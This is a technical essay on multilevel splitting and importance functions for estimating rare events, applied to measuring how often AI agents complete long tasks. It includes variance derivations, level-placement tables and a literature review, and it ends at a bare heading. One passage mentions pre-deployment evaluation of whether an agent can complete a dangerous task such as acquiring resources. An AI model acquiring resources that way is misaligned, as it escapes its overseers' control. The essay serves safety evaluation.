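# Importance functions and level placement in multilevel splitting, and their use for AI agent task progress

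## How multilevel splitting estimates a rare success

Multilevel splitting is a simulation method for estimating the probability of an event too rare to count directly. It divides the path to the event into stages and copies the runs that complete each stage, so that the copies continue from there. Multiplying the fractions of runs that complete each stage gives the estimate. Physicists developed the method around 1950 to estimate how much radiation leaks through a shield, and engineers have since used it for telecommunication networks and air traffic. It also suits an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) when the agent completes a long task only once in thousands of attempts. How well the method works depends largely on the importance function, which scores how far a run has progressed, and the levels, which are the scores at which runs are copied.

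### Why counting successes is not enough

Let $P$ be the full-task success probability, the chance that one unaided run from the start completes the whole task. We can estimate $P$ by making $n$ independent runs and taking the fraction that succeed. The variance of this estimate is $P(1-P)/n$, which is small when $P$ is small even if the error is large relative to $P$. A more useful measure is therefore the relative variance, the variance divided by $P^2$. For plain repetition, this is $(1-P)/(nP)$. When $P$ is small, it is about $1/(nP)$, the reciprocal of the expected number of successes.

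If $P$ = 1/10,000, a thousand runs have a 90% chance of producing no successes. Reducing the relative error (the square root of the relative variance) to 10% takes about a million runs. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single attempt at a long software task can last hours. Successes also become rarer as tasks get longer, because one wrong decision can spoil the result. $P$ still matters to developers. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who wants to know, before deployment, how likely an agent is to complete a dangerous task such as acquiring resources.

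### From particles to levels

The radiation problem was similar. When a shield is thick, a simulation can follow a great many particles with almost none getting through. In a 1948 RAND memorandum, *Particle histories for plane slabs*, Herman Kahn considered the tradeoff between simulating many simple particle histories and fewer complicated ones. In 1951, Kahn and Harris published a rule for splitting particles. When a particle enters a more important region, the simulation replaces it with two that each carry half its weight and move independently from then on. More of the computation then goes to particles deep in the shield, which are the informative ones.

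Splitting was still used mainly for particle transport when *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) reviewed the method. Researchers have since applied related methods to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version that sets its levels during the run, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a similar chain of nested events to reach increasingly severe responses.

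The state of a run is everything that affects its future. For an agent, this means the files and installed software, the conversation so far, and its remaining time or token budget. A run ends either in the rare event (the completed task) or in failure, when the agent gives up or exhausts the budget. The importance function $h$ gives each state a number meant to rank how close it is to the rare event. According to *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025), a higher value should mean a higher probability of seeing the event in a run that starts from that state.

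A level is a threshold value of $h$. There are $m$ levels, and the last is the event itself. A run reaches level $k$ the first time its score is at or above that threshold, and this still counts if the score later falls. The run's state when it first reaches a level is its entrance state for that level. Two runs can enter the same level in very different states, because $h$ reduces a whole file system and a long conversation to one number.

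Finally, the conditional probability $p_k$ is the chance of reaching level $k$ for a run that has reached level $k-1$. Nobody completes the task without having reached every level on the way, so

$$P = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m.$$

That is an exact identity. Splitting helps because three factors near one in ten are much easier to measure than a single probability near one in a thousand.

### The algorithm with one set of counts

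Fixed-effort splitting starts a preset number of runs, $n$, at each level. Suppose a task has three levels, the third being completion, and $n$ = 200.

1. Start 200 runs from the beginning of the task. Stop each when it fails or reaches level 1. Twenty reach it, and the experimenter saves their entrance states. The first pass rate is 20/200 = 0.1.
2. Start 200 new runs from those 20 saved states, ten from each, with fresh randomness. Thirty reach level 2 before failing, so the second pass rate is 30/200 = 0.15.
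3. Start 200 runs from the 30 new entrance states. Since 200 is not a multiple of 30, every state gets six copies and 20 of the states, drawn at random, get a seventh. Sixteen runs finish the task, a pass rate of 0.08.

The estimate of $P$ is 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.08 = 0.0012, or about one success in 830 attempts. If no run had passed one of the stages, the procedure would have stopped there and returned an estimate of zero.

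Each restart can also begin from a saved state drawn at random. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) identifies this version with sequential Monte Carlo, a wider family of methods that repeatedly discard and copy runs in a simulated population. Dividing the restarts evenly among the saved states gives slightly lower variance and requires no extra computation. Garvels and Kroese (1998), in *A Comparison of RESTART Implementations*, worked out both variances for a two-stage problem. With 20 saved states and 200 restarts, differences between the saved states enter the variance with a weight of 9 under even division and 9.95 under random draws.

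For comparison, 600 plain runs at $P$ = 0.0012 would produce 0.72 successes on average, and about half the time they would produce none. Their relative variance is 1.39. If the three pass rates above are the true conditional probabilities and all entrance states at a level are equally promising, the formula of Garvels and Kroese gives the splitting estimate a relative variance of

$$\prod_{k=1}^{3}\left(1+\frac{1-p_k}{n\,p_k}\right)-1 \approx 0.136,$$

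about a tenth as much. The relative error is still 37%, so 600 restarts buy a rough figure here and no more.

### Why the product is unbiased

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true value. It is not obvious that splitting gives an unbiased estimate, because its stages are not independent. If several of the 20 states saved at level 1 happen to be unusually good, their copies may do well in the second stage and their descendants in the third. When factors are correlated, the average of their product does not generally equal the product of their averages.

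L'Ecuyer and colleagues prove the result by induction, assuming that the expected pass rate of each stage is $p_k$ given the counts from earlier stages. Strictly, this assumption holds only when all the entrance states at a level are equally promising. Otherwise, a high count in stage two is evidence that more promising states were among those copied, which changes the expected pass rate of stage three. The result still holds, but the induction has to track the quality of the saved states as well as the counts.

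So let $q(x)$ be the success probability from state $x$, the chance that a run now in $x$ goes on to complete the task. Write $\hat p_k$ for the observed pass rate of stage $k$ and $\bar q_k$ for the average of $q$ over the entrance states saved at level $k$. Now follow the quantity

$$M_k = \hat p_1 \hat p_2 \cdots \hat p_k \, \bar q_k,$$

set to zero if no run reached level $k$. Before the first stage there is only the starting state, so $M_0 = P$. After the last stage every saved state is a completed task with $q = 1$, and $M_m$ is simply the splitting estimate. It remains to show that one more stage leaves the expected value of $M$ where it was.

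A run from state $x$ can complete the task only by first reaching the next level in some state $y$, so $q(x)$ is the average of $q(y)$ over all runs from $x$, counting runs that fail first as zero. The $n$ restarts use each saved state equally often, so the average of $q$ over their starting points is $\bar q_k$. Adding up $q(y)$ over the restarts that reach the next level and dividing by $n$ gives $\hat p_{k+1}\bar q_{k+1}$, so the expected value of this product is $\bar q_k$. Multiplying both by the earlier pass rates shows that the expected value of $M_{k+1}$, given everything so far, is $M_k$. By induction, the expected value of the estimate is $P$.

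The argument holds even if $h$ is a poor score or the levels are badly placed. It requires that every restart begin in a state some run reached, with all of that state restored, and that the run continue under unchanged dynamics. Repetitions that died out also have to be included in the average as zeros, because discarding them leads to an overestimate of $P$.

These conditions are hard to meet with software agents. Liu and colleagues note that restoring only the conversation and the working directory misses packages that the agent installed elsewhere on the machine. Their system, SPROUT, runs each attempt in a small virtual machine and saves the whole file system after every turn, together with the agent's context. It also forbids background processes, so that nothing that persists between turns is stored only in memory. Simulated users need the same care. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark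 of how agents recover from errors, the simulated user generates new replies for each continuation instead of repeating the recorded ones.

Restoring a saved state faithfully is not enough to make branching a form of splitting. In SPROUT's search, the model reads feedback on a failed attempt, picks a point to return to, and writes the first turn of the new continuation with that feedback in its context. This search raised the share of tasks that the model Kimi K3 solved on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, from 72.3% to 98.2%. Because the search uses outside feedback, the 98.2% does not estimate the success rate of a single unaided run. Milestone tests that start an agent from hand-prepared states fail a different condition of the proof, since the agent may never reach those states by itself.

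Importance sampling, the other standard approach to rare events, changes the dynamics to make the event more likely, then corrects each run by a likelihood ratio. *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) notes that splitting leaves the simulated system unchanged, but usually requires knowing in advance a score for monitoring progress.

### Counting the work as well as the variance

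A fair comparison of methods must account for the work each estimate takes. The work-normalised variance does this by multiplying the variance of an estimate by the expected work of producing it. Doubling the number of repetitions halves the variance and doubles the work, so comparing two methods by this product is the same as comparing their variances for equal expected work. Dividing the product by $P^2$ gives a relative version that can be compared across tasks with different success probabilities.

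In the example, plain repetition would need about 6,100 runs to match the relative variance of 0.136. If a restarted run takes as much work on average as a run from the beginning, splitting needs about a tenth of the work. If saving and restoring machines doubles the work for every run, the advantage falls to a factor of five. Failed continuations can easily account for most of the work. L'Ecuyer and colleagues observe that in queueing models much of the work goes into following failing runs from a high level back to the bottom. An agent stuck late in a task may likewise use its entire remaining budget before the run counts as a failure.

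### Fixed effort and fixed splitting

Fixed splitting, the older alternative to fixed effort, splits every run that reaches a level into $c$ copies, however many runs get there. The estimate is the number of runs that finish divided by the largest number that could have finished. It is also unbiased, but the number of runs in progress is now random, and on average it is multiplied by $cp$ at every level.

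In *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999) treated the copies as a branching process, a model of a population in which each individual leaves a random number of offspring. In their simplest case, each split makes $c$ copies, and every level has the same conditional probability $p$ regardless of the entrance state. If $cp$ is below one, the population dies out, so the work stays bounded but the relative variance grows geometrically with the number of levels. If $cp$ is above one, the relative variance stays bounded but the work grows geometrically. At $c = 1/p$, on average one copy from each split reaches the next level, and both the work and the relative variance grow only in proportion to the number of levels. The work-normalised variance is then as low as possible, to leading order, as the event becomes rarer. The same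 result holds when there are finitely many types of entrance state with different chances of reaching later levels, except that $p$ is replaced by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of passage probabilities between types.

Their experiments roughly show how sharp the optimum is. One estimated the probability that a queue in a queueing network reaches 40 jobs before the system empties, which is 2.02 × 10⁻¹⁵. It used 20 levels, and the theory recommended about 5.4 copies. Each setting got roughly 500 seconds of computing time.

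| Copies per run at each level | Estimate (× 10⁻¹⁵) | Reported relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 | 182% |
| 4 | 2.10 | 17% |
| 5 | 1.98 | 6.2% |
| 6 | 2.06 | 7.1% |
| 7 | 1.96 | 13% |
| 8 | 1.49 | 34% |
| 9 | 2.92 | 113% |

With five copies the budget allowed 490,000 runs from the start, but with eight it allowed only 1,150. When there are many levels, even rounding the number of copies can increase the error. For the same event with 40 levels, the best number of copies was 2.33. Using two copies throughout gave a relative error of 20%, while choosing randomly between two and three, with an average of 2.33, reduced it to 6.3%.

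However, $1/p$ is unknown beforehand, because $p$ is one of the quantities the experiment is meant to estimate. Fixed effort avoids this problem by adjusting the number of copies to the number of runs that reached the level. Garvels and Kroese compared fixed splitting with fixed effort on two queues in series, measuring computing time multiplied by squared relative error. Fixed splitting was 1.5 to 27 times worse across four settings.

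L'Ecuyer and colleagues show that fixed splitting with exactly the right number of copies outperforms fixed effort in the limit of very many levels. With 200 runs per level and every $p_k$ at 0.1, the formulas give relative variances of 1.8 for fixed splitting and 4.8 for fixed effort at 40 levels, but 0.135 and 0.141 at three levels. Fixed effort is therefore almost as precise for a task with only a few levels. A more practical drawback of fixed effort is storage. It can set the number of copies only after a whole stage finishes, so it must keep every entrance state from that stage. Fixed splitting can follow one family of runs at a time and hold at most one state per level. This difference may matter when each state is a disk image.

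### Ranking states and cutting the ranking

Fixed effort sets the number of copies. The remaining choices are the importance function, which ranks the states, and the levels, which divide that ranking into stages. They are easy to confuse because both determine where copying happens. Only the order of the states matters in choosing the importance function, so replacing $h$ with its square root or logarithm, and moving the thresholds to match, doesn't change which runs the method copies or when.

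Suppose $h$ counts how many of 40 tests an agent's program passes. Putting the levels at 10, 25 and 40 instead of 20, 30 and 40 changes the conditional probabilities and therefore the variance, which in the ideal case is smallest when those probabilities are equal. An experimenter can adjust the levels after looking at a few pass rates. If $h$ ranks programs poorly, the problem is harder to notice and can do more damage. *On the importance function in splitting simulation* (Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese, 2002) shows that the natural score for a system with several dimensions is usually not the best one, and L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that a bad score may leave the variance higher than with no splitting at all. For example, two programs that each pass 25 tests receive equal shares of the restarts, even if one has a sound design and the other needs a complete rewrite before it can pass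 another test. Moving the levels cannot separate them, because $h$ gives both the same score.

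## Why the conditional probabilities should be equal

When the importance function is fixed, moving a level changes the conditional probabilities on either side of it, but the product of all the conditional probabilities stays at $P$. If the stages are independent and each gets the same number of runs, the variance is smallest when these probabilities are equal. The best number of stages is harder to determine because it depends on the resources each run takes.

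### The variance for independent stages

Suppose each stage consists of $n$ runs, and each run in stage $k$ passes with probability $p_k$ whatever happened in the other runs. As Garvels and colleagues note, the stages are independent in this way when the chance of reaching the next level is the same from every entrance state. The pass rate $\hat p_k$ is then a binomial count divided by $n$. It has mean $p_k$ and variance $p_k(1-p_k)/n$, so its mean square is

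$$E[\hat p_k^2] = p_k^2 + \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n} = p_k^2\left(1+\frac{1-p_k}{n\,p_k}\right).$$

For independent pass rates, the mean square of the product is the product of the mean squares. Dividing by $P^2$ and subtracting 1 gives the relative variance of the estimate:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{m}\left(1+\frac{1-p_k}{n\,p_k}\right)-1.$$

This is the formula of Garvels and Kroese that gave 0.136 for the example with three levels and 200 runs per level. When $n$ is large, the terms that contain $1/n^2$ and higher powers hardly matter, and what remains is a sum with one term per stage:

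$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1-p_k}{n\,p_k}.$$

According to L'Ecuyer and colleagues, this approximation requires the number of runs per level, $n$, to be much larger than $(m-1)(1-p)/p$, where $m$ is the number of levels and $p$ is their common conditional probability. With nine levels and $p$ = 0.2, this expression equals 32, so a few hundred runs per level are enough.

Real stages are seldom independent. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2018) expresses the relative variance of fixed splitting as the sum of two parts. The first part is the sum above, with the expected number of runs at each stage in place of $n$. The second comes from differences between entrance states at the same level, and it vanishes when those states are equally promising. The placement results below concern the first part.

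### The proof

Write $u_k = -\ln p_k$, so that a harder stage has a larger $u_k$. Since the $p_k$ multiply to $P$, the $u_k$ add up to $-\ln P$, and moving the levels only shares out this total differently. In the new variable,

$$\frac{1-p_k}{p_k} = e^{u_k}-1,$$

which is a convex function of $u_k$: it rises ever more steeply. The average of a convex function over several points is never less than its value at their average (Jensen's inequality), so

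$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(e^{u_k}-1\right)\;\ge\; e^{-\ln P/m}-1 \;=\; P^{-1/m}-1,$$

with equality only when all the $u_k$ are the same. For a fixed $P$ and a fixed number of levels, the first-order variance is therefore smallest when every $p_k$ equals $P^{1/m}$, and its value there is $m(P^{-1/m}-1)/n$. Moving a level away from this position makes one neighbouring stage harder and the other easier by the same amount of $u$, and the harder stage adds more variance than the easier one saves.

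The result also holds for the exact formula. The logarithm of each factor in the product is $\ln(n-1+e^{u_k})-\ln n$. Its second derivative, $(n-1)e^{u_k}/(n-1+e^{u_k})^2$, is positive when $n > 1$, so the same inequality applies. When $n = 1$, the logarithm is linear in $u_k$ and the relative variance is $1/P-1$ wherever the levels are, because a single run per stage amounts to one ordinary attempt.

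Garvels and Kroese also let the number of runs differ between stages. For given conditional probabilities and a fixed total, the first-order variance is smallest when the number of runs in stage $k$ is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-p_k)/p_k}$. A stage with a pass rate of 0.1 should then get three times as many runs as one with a pass rate of 0.5. They then use a Lagrange multiplier to find that the $p_k$ should all be equal, which makes the numbers of runs equal again. But a Lagrange multiplier only locates a stationary point, and the second derivative shows that this one is a minimum only if the common probability is below 1/2. Above 1/2, an experimenter who can move runs between stages can lower the variance by merging some of the levels.

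Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues arrive at equal numbers of runs for a different problem, in which an agent has failed every test at every milestone, so there are no pass rates to go by. Roughly, if milestone $k$ has had $n_k$ failed tests, the results are plausible only if the pass probabilities are small enough to keep $n_1p_1+\dots+n_mp_m$ below some constant. The largest possible product of the $p_k$ is then proportional to $1/(n_1n_2\cdots n_m)$. For a given total number of tests, this maximum is smallest, and the evidence against a high risk strongest, when all the $n_k$ are equal. In the limit, their theorem applies this to the milestones in the parts of the task that the agent rarely completes within its budget of attempts. The other milestones need almost no tests.

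Levels with equal conditional probabilities are seldom equally spaced on the score. Garvels and colleagues work out the case of a one-dimensional process that cannot jump over a level. If the probability that a run reaches $\ell$ falls like $e^{-\beta\ell}$, levels with a common conditional probability $p$ are $-\ln(p)/\beta$ apart. For example, if 80% of the programs that pass one test also pass the next, levels with $p$ = 0.2 are about seven tests apart. If the later tests are harder, the levels have to be closer together. Because the conditional probabilities are unknown at the start, *A Two-Step Branching Splitting Model Under Cost Constraint for Rare Event Analysis* (Lagnoux-Renaudie, 2009) presents a two-step algorithm.

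### How many levels to use

Consider a stage with conditional probability $ab$, and put a new level inside it so that the two halves have probabilities $a$ and $b$. The variance term of the undivided stage is

$$\frac{1}{ab}-1=\left(\frac1a-1\right)+\left(\frac1b-1\right)+\left(\frac1a-1\right)\left(\frac1b-1\right),$$

divided by $n$. With the new level, only the first two terms on the right remain. For $a$ = $b$ = 1/20 the undivided stage contributes 399 and the two halves contribute 19 each, so nearly all of the variance was in the cross term. If the extra $n$ runs were free, more levels would always be better.

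They usually aren't. Suppose every run costs the same at every level, and the experimenter can afford $C$ runs in all. Each of the $m$ levels then gets $n = C/m$ runs, and with equal conditional probabilities the relative variance is about

$$\frac{m^2\left(P^{-1/m}-1\right)}{C}.$$

A larger $m$ makes each stage easier but leaves fewer runs for it. To find the best compromise, treat $m$ as continuous and let $u = -\ln(P)/m$ be the common value of the $u_k$. The relative variance becomes

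$$\frac{(\ln P)^2}{C}\cdot\frac{e^u-1}{u^2}.$$

Only the second factor depends on the number of levels. Setting its derivative to zero gives $u = 2(1-e^{-u})$, whose positive solution is $u \approx 1.594$. The best conditional probability is therefore $e^{-1.594} \approx 0.203$, or about one in five, no matter how rare the event is. The best number of levels is about $-0.63\ln P$. Lagnoux, in *Rare Event Simulation* (2005), obtained the same equation and solution for fixed splitting, with about five copies per split.

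The literature more often recommends $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and $m = -\ln(P)/2$. Garvels and Kroese reach these values by minimising $m^2P^{-1/m}$, which leaves out the "$-1$" in the formula above, and L'Ecuyer and colleagues make the same simplification. The function to minimise is then $e^u/u^2$, which is smallest at $u = 2$. Garvels and Kroese justify the step by saying that $P$ is small, but the omitted 1 has to be small compared with $1/p$, and at the optimum $1/p$ stays between five and seven and a half even for extremely small $P$. Using $e^{-2}$ in place of 0.203 raises the relative variance by only 3.4%, but Garvels and Kroese's closed formula overstates the variance at $p = e^{-2}$ by 16%.

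For an event with probability one in a million, the first-order formula gives the following values:

| Levels $m$ | Conditional probability | Relative variance × $C$ | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 891 | 89,100 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 324 | 32,400 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 296 | 29,600 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 295 | 29,500 |
| 14 | 0.37 | 330 | 33,000 |
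| 20 | 0.50 | 398 | 39,800 |

In Lagnoux's table, the optimum for this case is also nine stages. Any common probability from 0.13 to 0.30 gives a variance within 5% of the lowest possible. Using too many levels is somewhat safer than using too few. Doubling the nine levels to eighteen raises the variance by 27%, whereas cutting them to four raises it by 66%.

With few runs, the first-order values of the relative variance are too low, but the best number of levels hardly changes. For $C$ = 600, the exact formula gives a relative variance of 0.61 at both eight and nine levels, compared with a first-order value of 0.49. The earlier example, with $P$ = 0.0012 and 600 runs, would ideally have four levels. Four equal stages of 150 runs give a relative variance of 0.122, and three equal stages of 200 runs give 0.131.

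At the optimum, the relative variance is about $1.54(\ln P)^2/C$. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with the square of the logarithm of $P$, whereas for plain repetition it is proportional to $1/P$. If $P$ falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, plain repetition needs a million times as many runs, and ideal splitting needs four times as many. L'Ecuyer and colleagues give an example with $P = 10^{-20}$ and 20 levels of probability 1/10. With 1,000 runs per level, or 20,000 in total, the relative variance is about 0.18, which is a relative error of 42%. They call the setting unrealistic because it assumes independent stages and perfectly placed levels.

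### Why users of RESTART choose one half

A different recommendation, $p$ = 1/2, comes from RESTART (REpetitive Simulation Trials After Reaching Thresholds), a variant of splitting. When a run rises to a level, the simulation makes several copies. One continues as the original, and each of the others stops as soon as its score falls back below the level where it began.

L'Ecuyer and colleagues report in their survey that an early analysis of RESTART led to $e^{-2}$ and that a more careful one showed the conditional probabilities "should be as small as possible". The word "small" is evidently a slip. It is hard to reconcile with the recommended value they then give, 1/2, and Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano (2011), in *The Rare Event Simulation Method RESTART*, state that the probabilities should be as close to 1 as possible, which means placing the levels as close together as possible.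 In practice the number of copies must be a whole number greater than one. The smallest choice is two copies per level, which corresponds to a conditional probability of 1/2.

Close levels are cheap in RESTART because the copies they produce are short. In the idealised analysis, dividing a stage reduces the variance without adding a fixed charge for another round of full-length runs, so the gain never quite stops. It soon becomes tiny, though. Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano bound the loss from using a finite number of levels, compared with unlimited levels, by the factor

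$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p\,(\ln p)^2},$$

where $p$ is the smallest of the conditional probabilities. The bound is 1.04 at $p$ = 0.5, 1.53 at 0.1 and 4.62 at 0.01. So levels at one half give up at most 4%. If the score can take only a few values, and the probability of moving from each to the next is below one half, their advice is to put a level at every value.

The advice does not apply to fixed effort when every run takes the same amount of computation. In that case, $p$ = 1/2 gives a relative variance 35% above the minimum (see the row for 20 levels in the table). The increase is modest but brings no benefit, and the experimenter also has to save and restore states at more than twice as many levels.

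The work RESTART needs also grows slowly as the probability falls, like the work found above. Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano consider a simulator that takes a tenth of a millisecond per event and compare estimates of equal precision. For probabilities of $10^{-6}$, $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-14}$, plain simulation would take 11 hours, 13 years and 127 millennia, while ideal RESTART would take 9, 23 and 44 seconds. The RESTART times leave out the overhead of restoring states and any difference between entrance states, both of which can be large.

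### When closer levels make runs cheaper

Lagnoux treats the cost of a run as a function of how hard its stage is. Let $g(p)$ be the average cost of a run in a stage with conditional probability $p$, and let $C$ now be the total cost. With equal stages, the relative variance is

$$\frac{(\ln P)^2}{C}\cdot\frac{g(p)\,(1/p-1)}{(\ln p)^2}.$$

If the computational effort $g$ is constant, the optimal $p$ is again 0.203. If $g$ is proportional to $1/p$, the optimum rises to about 0.52, which for $P = 10^{-12}$ means using 42 stages instead of 17. It is therefore better to use more, easier stages when harder stages take more computation.

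Another of her examples has no best number of levels. A random walk takes steps up or down with equal probability, and it fails if it drops one step below its starting point before climbing $k$ steps above it. It succeeds with probability $p = 1/(k+1)$ and takes $k = 1/p-1$ steps on average. If work is measured in steps, the second factor in the formula is $(1/p-1)^2/(\ln p)^2$, which keeps falling towards 1 as $p$ approaches 1. In theory, the best design therefore has infinitely many levels, but levels in the walk can be no closer than a single step, so the largest possible $p$ is 1/2.

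Milestones in an agent's task can behave in a similar way. Suppose $m$ milestones divide the task into equal shares of work, and a run that starts at one of them stops on reaching the next or on failing to. If each such run costs $1/m$ of a full attempt, then $n$ runs at every milestone cost as much as $n$ full attempts, whatever $m$ is. The relative variance is about

$$\frac{m\left(P^{-1/m}-1\right)}{n},$$

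with one factor of $m$ where the equal-cost formula has two. This decreases steadily as $m$ grows and approaches $-\ln(P)/n$, so once again there is no finite optimum.

This explains some simulation results in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024), which studied a method that estimates an agent's success rate by testing it on each milestone separately and multiplying the pass rates. In one simulation, a task had two milestones, each with a success rate of 1/20, so $P$ = 1/400. The paper compared 100 full attempts with 100 runs at each milestone, counting the two as equal effort, and repeated both experiments ten million times. The variance of the estimate from full attempts was 9.5 times that of the milestone estimate. The exact formula gives a relative variance of 3.99 for full attempts and $1.19^2-1$ = 0.416 for the milestone method,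 a ratio of 9.6.

In further simulations they varied the number of milestones while holding the overall success rate fixed. The largest improvement came from the first division of the task, and eight milestones did nearly as well as sixteen. For $P$ = 1/400 and 100 runs per milestone, the exact formula produces the same pattern:

| Milestones | Relative variance | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.99 | 200% |
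| 2 | 0.416 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.146 | 38% |
| 8 | 0.093 | 30% |
| 16 | 0.075 | 27% |
| Unlimited | 0.062 | 25% |

With eight milestones, each stage has a success rate of 0.47, and little of the cross term is left to remove. The 25% limit comes from using 100 runs per milestone, and only more runs can reduce it.

The factor of 9.5 assumes that an agent which fails the first milestone still uses up a whole attempt, so that 100 full attempts use the same budget as 200 half-length runs. If attempts stop at that failure, 95% of them end halfway, and 100 attempts use only as much of the budget as 52.5 complete ones. The same budget would then allow about 190 full attempts, and the advantage of the two milestones would drop to a factor of five. A smaller variance also does not guarantee an accurate answer. Højmark and colleagues also found that the milestone method introduces bias, which more milestones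 or more runs do not average away.

Restoring a saved machine also costs something, and this is enough to bring back a finite optimum. Let each restart cost a fraction $s$ of a full attempt in addition to the $1/m$ for the work itself. For a total cost of $C$ full attempts, the relative variance is

$$\frac{m\left(P^{-1/m}-1\right)(1+sm)}{C}.$$

When $P$ is one in a million and the overhead is 5% of an attempt, the best number of levels is 17. If the overhead is half an attempt, the best number is 10, close to the nine that is best when all runs use the same amount of compute. An agent that uses its whole remaining budget before failing has much the same effect as a large overhead, because failed runs then use most of the compute and shorter stages do little to shorten them.

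The evaluator therefore needs to know how much a run from each level costs, including failed runs, before choosing the number of levels. If all runs cost the same, four levels are best for a task with $P$ = 1/400, and using eight would raise the variance by 28%. Under the cost assumption of Højmark and colleagues, using eight levels instead of four would reduce the variance by more than a third.

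## What an uneven milestone sequence does to variance

Milestones usually follow the structure of a task, so their conditional probabilities are seldom equal. Small differences add little variance. But if one milestone is far harder than the rest, splitting can be less precise than plain repetition on the same budget, and most experiments will return an estimate of exactly zero. Moving runs to the harder milestones recovers some of the lost precision, but a severe bottleneck usually requires a new level inside the hard step.

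### Four sequences with the same success probability

Suppose a task has $P = 10^{-6}$ and six milestones, the last being completion, with 100 runs at each. If the stages are independent, the variance formulas for equal numbers of runs apply directly. The estimate is zero whenever some stage has no passes, which happens with probability

$$1-\prod_{k=1}^{6}\left(1-(1-p_k)^{100}\right).$$

The conditional probabilities in each of these four sequences multiply to one in a million:

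| Sequence | Conditional probabilities | Relative variance, first-order | Relative variance, exact | Chance of a zero estimate | Total runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | six at 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.016% | 32,400 |
| Mixed | three at 0.05, three at 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 1.8% | 41,400 |
| Half certain | three at 0.01, three at 1 | 2.97 | 6.88 | 75% | 178,200 |
| Bottleneck | five at 0.9, one at 0.0000017 | 5,905 | 5,938 | 99.98% | 354 million |

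In the mixed sequence, each hard milestone adds 0.95/(100 × 0.05) = 0.19 to the first-order variance and each easy one adds 0.04. The exact variance of the whole sequence is $1.19^3 \times 1.04^3 - 1$. The last column uses the first-order formula, with the same number of runs at all six milestones.

The mixed and half-certain sequences both come from the even one by dividing three of the probabilities by some factor $f$ and multiplying the other three by it. The first-order variance is then $0.06\,(5f+5/f-1)$, which changes very little when $f$ is close to 1. An error of a factor of 1.5 at every milestone raises the variance by 9%, and a factor of two raises it by 28%, so there is little reason to spend much effort on making the milestone probabilities exactly equal. A factor of ten, however, makes the variance 5.5 times as large.

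The half-certain sequence also wastes half its runs on milestones that every run passes. These milestones add no variance, but the 100 runs at each one provide no information, and the three remaining milestones have to account for the whole factor of a million.

In the bottleneck sequence, the five easy milestones add 0.006 to the relative variance and the hard one adds 5,905. The relative variance of 600 plain runs would be 1,667, so if all runs cost the same, splitting has about 3.6 times the variance of plain runs. When the hard milestone comes last, about 354 of the 600 plain runs get far enough to attempt it, whereas splitting starts only 100 runs there. If each splitting run covers a sixth of the task and costs a sixth as much as a plain run, the same budget buys only 100 plain runs, and their variance is 1.7 times that of splitting. Under either cost assumption, the experimenter still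 has to estimate a probability near one in a million by counting successes directly.

### Why a zero estimate says so little

The estimate is unbiased for all four sequences, so when zeros are common, the nonzero estimates must be too high on average. With the bottleneck, about one experiment in 5,900 gets a run past the hard milestone. In those experiments, the observed pass rate at that milestone is at least 1/100, and the estimate of $P$ is near 0.006, almost 6,000 times the true value. For the half-certain sequence, the smallest possible nonzero estimate is $(1/100)^3$, which equals the true value. About 5% of experiments return this estimate, 75% return zero, and the remaining 20% return at least twice the true value.

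A zero from a bottleneck is weak evidence because almost any small probability would have produced it. A hundred failures in a row have a probability of 99.98% if the chance of passing is 0.0000017, 99% if it is one in 10,000, and still 90% if it is one in 1,000. The 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of passing is about 0.03. If the hard milestone comes last and the five others are known to have probability 0.9, $P$ could be as high as 0.017, or 17,000 times its true value. If it comes first, splitting has no entrance states from which to start the later stages, so their conditional probabilities remain unknown and the limit on $P$ is 0.03. (The allocation result of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues for agents that fail every test assumes that the evaluator can start runs at every milestone from prepared states.)

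The usual error bars can make a wrong estimate look perfectly precise. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* simulates a system of four repairable components that breaks down if they fail in a particular order within a time limit. A reference experiment with 318 million plain runs put the probability of a breakdown at about $5.2 \times 10^{-7}$. With 50,000 runs, both plain simulation and splitting with a coarse score gave an estimate of zero with a margin of error of zero. The margin is calculated from the spread of the observations, and there is no spread when they are all zero.

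Nonzero estimates can also lack a usable upper limit. Jegourel, Legay and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers*, give a confidence interval for splitting whose upper end, at 95% confidence, is

$$\frac{\hat P}{1-1.96\sqrt{V}},$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimate and $V$ its first-order relative variance. This is finite and positive only when $V$ is below 0.26. Even the sequence with six equal probabilities fails that condition at 100 runs per milestone and needs at least 208. The half-certain sequence needs 1,141, and the bottleneck about 2.3 million.

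Dividing a budget of runs too finely produces estimates of zero even when the levels are ideal. One way to use many computers is to run a small independent copy of the experiment on each and average the results. Jegourel and colleagues warn that a copy with too few runs will fail to pass from one level to the next. They say that a failed copy produces no valid estimate, but its zero should still be included in the average. Suppose ten computers each make ten runs at each milestone of the even sequence. Each copy then returns zero with probability 92%, and there is a 45% chance that all ten do. The average has a relative variance of 4.6, compared with 0.68 for one experiment with 100 runs per milestone.

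### Dividing the runs when the levels cannot move

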